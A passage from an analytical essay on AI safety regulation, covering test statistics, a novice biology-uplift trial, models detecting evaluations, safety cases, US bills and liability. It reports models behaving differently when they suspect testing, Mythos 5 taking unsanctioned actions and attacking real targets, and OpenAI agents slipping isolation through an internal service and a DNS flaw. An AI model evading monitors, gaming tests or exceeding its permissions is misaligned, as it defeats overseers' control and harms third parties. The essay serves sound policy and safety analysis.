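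The rule is a simplification, because governments usually have more than two options, such as requiring further tests or allowing a limited release. F can include lives as well as money, for example if a restriction delays a medicine. The rule also gives absurd results if M has no limit, as in some arguments about human extinction. The threshold then falls to zero, and even a far-fetched suspicion would justify any restriction.

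### Can scientists leave the costs to others?

The rule suggests a division of labour in which scientists estimate p, and politicians or judges weigh F against M. This is attractive because nobody elected the scientists, and philosophers such as Ernan McMullin have defended versions of it. Rudner objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 5 per cent has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5 per cent, and needed a standard of proof to do so.

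That reply overlooks that a scientist can give a range, or explain how unsure they are, without treating any single number as settled. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. One of her reasons concerns the form in which advisers must communicate their results. For example, an adviser who has to describe a risk as "low", "medium" or "high" must put a borderline case in one of those categories, and can reasonably consider which mistake would be worse.

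Douglas's main example shows how such choices can affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 settled their disagreements over slides by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

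A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, but classing them all as malignant will raise false alarms. Scientists normally guard against bias by hiding which animals received which dose, but that could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. AI testers make similar decisions when they record whether a model's vague answer about a pathogen counts as help.

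Scientists are still not entitled to believe whatever suits them, and Douglas says explicitly that wanting something to be true is no argument for it. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, answer a critic who wanted to keep risk assessment free of values by arguing that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Even so, the division of labour is worth aiming for. If pathologists published counts with and without the doubtful growths, a regulator could see how much the choice affected the result.

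### What a clean test shows

A test in which nothing goes wrong is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, especially for rare events. If a model behaves dangerously in 1 per cent of tasks, the chance that it gets through 300 independent tasks without doing so is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 clean results therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 1 per cent, but not lower ones.

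If no trials fail, a tester can roughly estimate the highest plausible failure rate by dividing three by the number of trials. To support a claim that a model fails less than once in a million tasks, the tester would need about three million tasks without a failure.

A model that fails once in a thousand tasks has a 74 per cent chance of passing a test of 300 tasks. If it handled a million similar tasks a day, it would fail about a thousand times a day. Frequent failures are much easier to find. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in the British institute's test, but a model that took them in one run in a thousand would almost certainly have taken none in 43.

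The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. An attacker will keep searching for a wording that works, so a low failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of safety against deliberate misuse.

The dioxin study had the same weakness. It used 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose had given cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, 50 rats would have produced half an extra case on average, which no statistical test could detect. Among millions of people, the same increase would mean tens of thousands of cancers. The study found no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose, and some scientists took this as a sign that small doses were safe. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in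 the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

One danger in the companies' safety frameworks is that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. AI models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models would also help a novice in a real laboratory.

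The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

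The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The table shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Task | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
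| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Every interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so Hong and colleagues reported no significant difference. That describes the strength of the evidence, but it is easily misread as a finding that AI made no difference. On the main outcome, the results are compatible with anything from AI reducing success by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

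The trial did rule out a large effect. The difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The team had planned the study assuming that AI would raise completion from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a rise from 12 to 27 per cent. Both increases are far outside the interval, so people were wrong to expect the models of mid-2025 to get a large share of novices through this work in eight weeks.

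The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an invented example with rounder numbers, two groups of 76 people attempt a task, one with AI help that truly raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent. On average, about eight people succeed without AI and 15 with it. Chance can easily obscure a difference that small, so a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would find no significant difference about 60 per cent of the time, even though AI had doubled the success rate. To detect the doubling 80 per cent of the time, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group.

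Suppose the two officials with thresholds of 1 and 50 per cent both think, before the trial, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, meaning that it doubles novices' success in this way. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous and 950 would make no difference. The trial would flag 20 of the dangerous models and about 24 of the others. A flagged model would then have about a 46 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one about a 3 per cent chance. Whatever the trial found, the official with the 1 per cent threshold would restrict the model and the official with the 50 per cent threshold would allow it.

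The real trial gave some signs that AI helped. Participants who had it were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Their success rate at growing cells was also higher, but with a P value of 0.059 it narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. Had the team chosen a 10 per cent level, the same result would have counted as evidence that AI helps novices. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But the team chose this analysis after seeing the results, and researchers who try enough analyses will sometimes find an effect by luck. The team's conclusion, that AI gave a modest benefit without substantially increasing completion, seems about right.

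The models' written knowledge may have been of limited use to people who could not spot mistakes in it. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and supplies for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and 40 per cent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to it. More skilled users might have got more out of the same models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, helped fund the trial. It and another funder each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it, and the team registered its main outcome in advance, so the funders had little opportunity to influence the result. Still, the industry helped pay for some of the best public evidence on whether its products are dangerous. That evidence is also becoming dated, because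 the models in use in December 2026 are far more capable than those tested. Even in February, Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Models that recognise a test

The value of statistics such as the 300 clean tasks depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that it does. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 413 records of AI tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 per cent. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

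A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or may notice and behave no differently. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit, though they concede that a model might also hide this ability. The scores also depend on the method. All the models rated conversations written by Anthropic's Claude as more lifelike than others, so a different mixture could change the models' ranking.

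Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which a model acted covertly more often when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they inserted reasoning about being tested. Because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that the reasoning affects behaviour. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar work on models that anyone can download, in which adding or removing such reasoning had little or no effect.

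*SayDo* (2026), a study of AI models controlling simulated robots, found that one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely considerably less often when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test. On hazardous tasks, the rate was 24 per cent in those episodes and 39 per cent in the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the model could have been more suspicious of tasks that were more obviously dangerous. In one episode, it considered that refusing might be correct, but decided that the test probably required it to pour a liquid, and did so. Recognising a test can therefore make behaviour worse as well as better. Mythos 5 also attacked real targets while reasoning that they were simulated.

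How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model is suspicious. Suppose suspicion itself reduces unsafe actions from 39 to 24 per cent, and the model is never suspicious in real use. If it suspects a test in a fifth of test episodes, testers will measure a rate of 36 per cent, close to the true 39. If it suspects a test in nine episodes out of ten, they will measure 25.5 per cent. Running more episodes would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish recognition scores beside their safety results. Developers would then have to explain in their safety cases why good behaviour in a recognisable test should continue outside it.

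### Tests that models outgrow

The simplest evidence of safety is that a model cannot do the dangerous thing at all. Testers can show this only with tasks hard enough for the model to fail, and they are running short of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

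The measure nearly stopped working in between. METR's progress report for February 2026 acknowledged that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. In March Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, discussed an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The model solved so many of the tasks that few were left to show the limit of its ability, and METR had often guessed how long people would need for the longest ones. The next month *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's famous chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete.

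With an interval that wide, the result can depend on the standard of proof. Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours. Someone who required proof of danger could decide against the safeguards because the lower end of the interval is under 40 hours, while someone who required proof of safety could impose them because the upper end is over it.

A 50 per cent success rate also means different things for different purposes. METR (2026) warned that people cannot hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. A criminal who can easily try again may need a much lower success rate.

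METR has since added longer tasks and open-ended ones that a computer cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks may delay the point at which models pass every task, but the results depend on human judges, who can disagree as the pathologists did over the rat livers.

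In the trial with novices, models that beat experts on written tests gave the novices little measurable help in the laboratory, so a high score is poor proof of danger. A low score would be better evidence of safety, but low scores are becoming rare.

### How strong should evidence of danger be?

There is a good case for demanding strong evidence before restricting a technology. False alarms also harm people, such as patients whose treatment is delayed, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. A low standard also gives power to whoever describes the worst disaster, since a larger M lowers the threshold without any new evidence that the disaster is likely. Predictions of danger are often wrong. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any. The forecasters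 in the biology trial expected AI to help the participants far more than it did.

Regulators can also keep making an emergency assumption after they have gained the knowledge they lacked when they adopted it. In a speech published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the speaker accepted that when American regulators knew little about the biology, they had reason to assume that almost no carcinogen had a safe dose. But the speaker complained that they were still assuming this nearly 30 years later.

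One argument against a strict standard of proof is that some harms, such as extinction, are irreversible, and waiting for strong evidence can mean acting too late. A strict standard also gives companies a reason to run weak studies. A company that must act only on significant evidence of danger can run a small trial, find no significant difference and carry on, even though a large trial might have found the effect. Good evidence also takes time to produce. The novices' trial was published about six months after it ended, and at METR's latest doubling rate, time horizons more than triple in that period.

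Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The harm done by a false alarm depends on how a government or company responds to the warning, so no single standard of proof fits every response. If a missed hazard would do 99 units of harm and a needless short delay would do one, the delay is justified when the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. If a needless permanent ban would do 99 units of harm, the threshold for the ban is 50 per cent. A 5 per cent chance of danger would therefore justify the delay but not the ban. But the delay is worthwhile only if testers can learn enough in that time to prevent the harm, which will be difficult if the model can detect when it is being tested or passes every test.

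## Who carries the burden of proof and who pays for harm

Tests of AI models are often inconclusive, but somebody still has to decide whether people may use the model. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof, because that party loses when the evidence is insufficient. The results of the trial with 153 novices, for example, were consistent with AI hindering their laboratory work and also with AI helping them a good deal. After a result like that, the model can be sold if a regulator must prove it dangerous, but not if the developer must prove it safe.

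A standard of near-certainty protects the public when a company has to prove that its technology is safe, but it protects the company when a regulator has to prove that the technology is harmful.

### Proof of danger, proof of safety and staged permission

When regulators or critics must prove danger, the product goes on sale first. Somebody has to notice harm, collect evidence, propose a restriction and defend it in court, and sales continue in the meantime. American regulation of asbestos worked this way. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years building its case and banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency did not ban the last type of asbestos in use until 2024, although doctors had known for decades that asbestos causes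 cancer.

When a developer must prove that a product is safe, the effect of the rule depends heavily on what happens if the official reviewing the evidence does nothing. Under a 1938 American law, a new medicine went on sale automatically unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a set period. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had no proof that it was dangerous, but she kept returning the application as incomplete. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress changed the rule in 1962, and a new medicine now stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

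*Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the European Union's checks before an AI system reaches the market with the British government's preference for acting afterwards and letting existing regulators adapt. The European burden of proof is lighter than it sounds, because the company that bears it can also be the judge. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants, for example, can usually carry out the required assessment itself.

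Permission can also widen as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the system's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

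If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 prescriptions, the error rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 without a mistake, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. An error that affects one patient in 2,000 would have a 78 per cent chance of not appearing among the first 500. That is tolerable for a skin cream, since most patients would notice a bad reaction and stop using it. But if the company replaced the model after the 600th patient, the count ought to start again, because the earlier results would come from a system no longer in use.

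Staged permission works best when early mistakes are small, quickly noticed and reversible. Some mistakes by a frontier model would meet these conditions, such as bad code that a programmer spots the same day. But if a model helped someone with a biological weapon, the harm could come months later and all at once.

### A danger that Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic reversed the usual burden of proof internally when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its safety framework called for stronger safeguards on any model that could significantly help a person with a basic scientific education to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one of the company's small trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Anthropic had ruled out this level of capability for every earlier model.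 It could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4, so it added the safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. They included filters that block dangerous conversations about such weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's testers therefore had to show the company's leaders that the model was below the threshold, and when they could not, the company released it with the extra safeguards. If the framework had required proof of danger, the same results would have allowed a release without them. The decision was a good one, but Anthropic gave up fairly little by making it, because it could still sell the model. A company might be less willing to apply the same rule if the missing evidence meant no release at all.

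OpenAI made a similar provisional judgement in August 2026, when it announced that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it did. With suitable tools, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended computer systems and work out how to attack them, largely on its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards while a model at that level is being developed, even if the company does not plan to release it.

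### Safety cases at OpenAI

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. The writer has to state a claim, explain the reasoning behind it and attach the evidence, so that a reviewer can see which step is weak.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. OpenAI would struggle to base a case on any one of these at present. Astra's abilities rule out a claim of inability for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's agents have escaped their controls. OpenAI accepts that alignment alone cannot yet prevent harm during research, which weakens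 the case for trustworthiness. Its AI graders have missed bad behaviour, which makes AI advisers hard to rely on.

The company therefore combines several weaker arguments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. During research, OpenAI mainly isolates and monitors the model. Staff may then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and OpenAI draws on their experience when deciding whether to release it. This is staged permission, much as in Utah, although the second stage is already risky.

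Several layers of protection are reassuring only if they fail independently. If four layers each missed one dangerous action in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one dangerous action in 10,000 would get past all four. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents used a single internal service, meant for fetching software components, both to leave messages for agents they were supposed to be isolated from and to reach the internet, so one weakness defeated two barriers. A safety case that multiplied the two barriers' failure rates would have badly underestimated the chance of both failing.

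The layers worked better on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that matches internet names to addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

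In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that AI developers would find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

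Even in aviation, a safety case can fail when its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. They had treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

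An independent reviewer is the obvious protection against this. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They may well find errors that OpenAI's staff have missed, but people whose company earns money from a release still make the final decision on it.

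### Three bills in Congress

American legislators have proposed moving that decision to the government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026.

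| | What the developer must show | Who examines the model | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Independent verification organisations | The government, which can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Enough to win approval before release | Independent verification organisations | The government, which can withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | That the model meets standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary, who can block an unacceptably dangerous model |

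Suppose that an evaluator tests whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and the result is inconclusive. Under the FRONTIER Act, the release would probably go ahead, because the government would have no clear evidence of danger and the developer would have no standard to meet. Under the MONITOR Act, the model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. Under the SAFE AI Act, the outcome would depend on the standard. The model would fail a standard that required the developer to rule out significant help, but it would pass one that only prohibited models shown to give such help.

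The SAFE AI Act also covers the use of a model by the developer's own staff. This matters because several of the recent incidents involved models that nobody outside the company could use. Maloy, the only Republican among the three sponsors, said in a press release from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that she wants companies to be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. But government evaluators would need to understand the models about as well as the people who built them. Most of the bill's measures would also not take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start much sooner. If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR recently estimated, they would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

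Anthropic had circulated its own proposal, which put a much heavier burden on the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe. The draft defines catastrophe much as California's SB 53 does. Outside evaluators would test the models, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

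Anthropic called these "sensible policies", and a precise test does protect a developer from an official who blocks a model on a hunch or for political reasons. But the test requires the danger to be "imminent", and a model that helps a novice with the early steps towards a virus may create a serious danger that is still many months away. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. That is plausible, because the Trump administration already operates something close to an approval system, which the MONITOR Act would in effect make formal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism. Anthropic chose caution when it had doubts about Claude Opus 4, yet it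 then proposed a law that would not have let the government act on such doubts.

### Paying for the harm

Beck's fourth cluster of questions begins with who decides on compensation. Liability law has its own burden of proof, which usually falls on the injured person. If the law requires fault, that person must show that a company was careless. If liability is strict, they need only show that the company's product or activity caused the harm.

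Suppose an AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers, as in the Medicare breach, and the hospital had to pay for repairs. To prove that the developer was careless, the hospital would need the developer's own records of how it had trained and supervised the agent. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so the hospital could concentrate on showing what the agent did. OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised in Australia for the company's agent doing something it was "not directed to" do, and a developer that had made such an apology would find the hospital's claim hard to resist.

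Another American proposal, Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senate negotiators have also discussed a "duty of care" for AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under such a duty, the claimant usually still has to prove carelessness, so it would help the hospital less than the SAFE AI Act's rule.

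The European Union has already eased the burden for some victims. Its revised product liability rules cover software, including AI systems, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers deal quite well with the problem of records that only the company holds. But the rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, not discrimination alone. The European Commission proposed a separate law to ease other claims over AI, including some for discrimination, but withdrew it in 2025. A job applicant rejected by a biased program therefore gains little from the new rules, and would probably gain little from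 the SAFE AI Act either.

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm to strangers, but only up to the amount it can pay. If a company worth 100 billion dollars takes a 1 per cent chance of causing ten trillion dollars of harm, the expected harm is 100 billion dollars. The company can lose no more than it has, so its own expected loss is only one billion dollars, and other people bear the other 99 per cent of the expected harm.

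Japanese law made Tokyo Electric Power, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, liable for the 2011 accident without limit and without any need to prove fault. The company could not pay, so the state set up a fund to finance the compensation and took control of the company in 2012. The compensation eventually passed ten trillion yen. Many victims received money, but taxpayers and electricity customers who had made none of the decisions about the plant shared the cost.

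### Precaution and the cost of delay

No fund can compensate people for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to pay or be paid. Beck and Ewald concluded that prevention has to replace compensation where damage is irreversible, and this is the main argument for the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for waiting but does not shift the burden of proof. A stronger version, drawn up by scientists and campaigners at a 1998 meeting in Wingspread, Wisconsin, puts the burden on whoever proposes an activity.

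German courts have also accepted precaution on incomplete evidence. Scherzberg's *Risikosteuerung durch Verwaltungsrecht* ("controlling risk through administrative law") cites the Federal Administrative Court's ruling on a nuclear power station planned at Wyhl, which held that the authorities must take even purely theoretical considerations and calculations into account. A regulator who applied that reasoning to AI could act on a well-argued forecast of loss of control before any model had caused a disaster.

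The main objection to demanding proof of safety is that nobody can fully prove that something is harmless. A model that has passed every test might still fail the next one, so a strict demand for proof would keep every model off the market forever. Delay also does harm. American regulators approved several beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, years later than their European counterparts, and critics argued that patients had died waiting. But practolol, a beta-blocker that British doctors were already prescribing, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s. The delay helped some patients and harmed others.

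Scherzberg adds that regulation is itself risky, because officials may misjudge a danger or replace it with a worse one. His examples include CFCs, which came into use as a safe alternative to poisonous and flammable refrigerants. A cautious official in the 1930s would probably have recommended them. He concludes that precaution should stop where the risks of regulating outweigh the risks it is meant to reduce.

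Defenders of precaution can accept most of this. A developer does not have to prove that its model is harmless. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are "safe enough", meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk, which developers can do with evidence. Losses from delay count as part of the harm done by a false alarm. A short delay to a chatbot is usually easy to make up, so the developer's burden can be heavy where the possible damage is irreversible and light elsewhere.

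The best argument for putting the burden on developers, though, is that they can investigate their products most cheaply. A company benefits from not looking for dangers if a regulator has to prove them, so requiring the company to prove safety gives it a reason to investigate. This argument does not answer the point about CFCs, since nobody at the time knew what to test for. Staged permission would not have helped either, because the damage to the ozone layer was not discovered for decades.

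Competition makes delay harder for a company that acts alone. In December 2026 OpenAI called for rules requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it, the points most likely to cause disputes.

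Beck also asked how far the people most seriously affected should take part in such decisions. The three American bills leave the judgement to officials and professional evaluators, so people harmed by AI would have their say mainly in court, after the harm. Giving them a say earlier would not always produce more caution. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, because for them waiting was the greater danger. The FDA later began to approve some drugs on early evidence, provided the makers completed further trials once the drugs were on sale. Many patients got treatment sooner, but some companies took years over the promised trials because they could already sell the drugs.

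## Who sets the acceptable level of risk

The AIDS patients who demanded experimental drugs were willing to take more risk than regulators would allow. Most people never get to make that choice. Someone else sets the acceptable level for everyone, including those who would have preferred a stricter one.

### Permission to poison a little

In *Risk Society*, Beck objected to the idea of acceptable levels for toxins in air, water and food. He conceded that a limit might prevent the worst, but argued that it also allowed industry to poison people a little. Once a government has set a limit for a pesticide, a farmer who stays below it has officially poisoned nobody, even if some of the pesticide remains in the food. Beck's complaint about testing pollutants one at a time also applied to limits, because experts set a separate one for each substance.

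In *Against Beck*, the philosophers Campbell and Currie (2006) called Beck's criticisms of risk analysis groundless. In their view, he confused risk with people's perception of it, distorted the use of probability and misunderstood insurance. They also rejected his case against permitting some exposure to toxic chemicals. They hold that risk is a matter of probability and harm and exists whether or not anyone perceives it, so people can be wrong about it.

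The case for allowing some exposure is stronger than Beck's case for allowing none. Some rocks release arsenic into groundwater, so a waterworks needs a limit above zero. Chlorine leaves traces of by-products in tap water that may cause cancer, but it also prevents cholera and typhoid. The United States once had a rule close to Beck's position. From 1958 the Delaney Clause banned food additives that caused cancer in people or animals at any dose. As laboratories learned to detect smaller traces, the clause came to cover pesticide residues that few scientists thought dangerous, and in 1996 Congress exempted pesticides from it.

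The same 1996 law supports Beck on accumulation, because it required regulators to consider the combined effect of pesticides that harm the body in the same way. His point about the lettuce also holds, and Campbell and Currie's own view of risk strengthens it, because if a danger exists whatever people think of it, a harmful dose is still harmful when it is legal.

### Twenty developers at 1 per cent

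Accumulation matters for AI because several companies are taking similar risks at the same time. Suppose 20 developers each accept a 1 per cent chance per year of causing the same kind of disaster, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent a year, even though every developer has kept to its limit.

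| Developers, each at 1% a year | Chance of at least one disaster in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 20 | 18% | 87% |

To keep the combined chance to 1 per cent a year, each of the 20 would need a limit of about 0.05 per cent, or one in 2,000.

The chances are probably not independent, because developers use similar methods and hire one another's staff. In the extreme case, all 20 models share a flaw that causes either 20 disasters in a year or none. The chance of any disaster in a year then falls to 1 per cent, but the average number per year is still 0.2.

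Each developer can use the same arithmetic as an excuse. With 19 others already running the risk, the joint chance is 17.4 per cent, and the twentieth raises it by only 0.8 percentage points, so each of the 20 can truthfully call its own contribution small.

### Limits in numbers and limits in words

Aviation regulators account for the way small risks add up by first setting a limit on the total. When they wrote the rules for large airliners, there had been roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, according to records, and aircraft system faults had caused about a tenth of them. The regulators therefore aimed for no more than one serious accident from system faults per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this limit equally among them, allowing each to occur no more than about once in a billion flight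 hours. The figure of 100 was a guess, but it is public and open to challenge.

Nuclear engineers also proposed numerical limits. Chauncey Starr, an American pioneer of risk analysis, suggested that nuclear power should never cause more than 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of everyday risks people accept, and that designers should aim far lower. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) quotes his lower target as 10^-8 deaths per person per year and also as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times as high. One of these figures must be a mistake, which readers can spot because the limit is a number.

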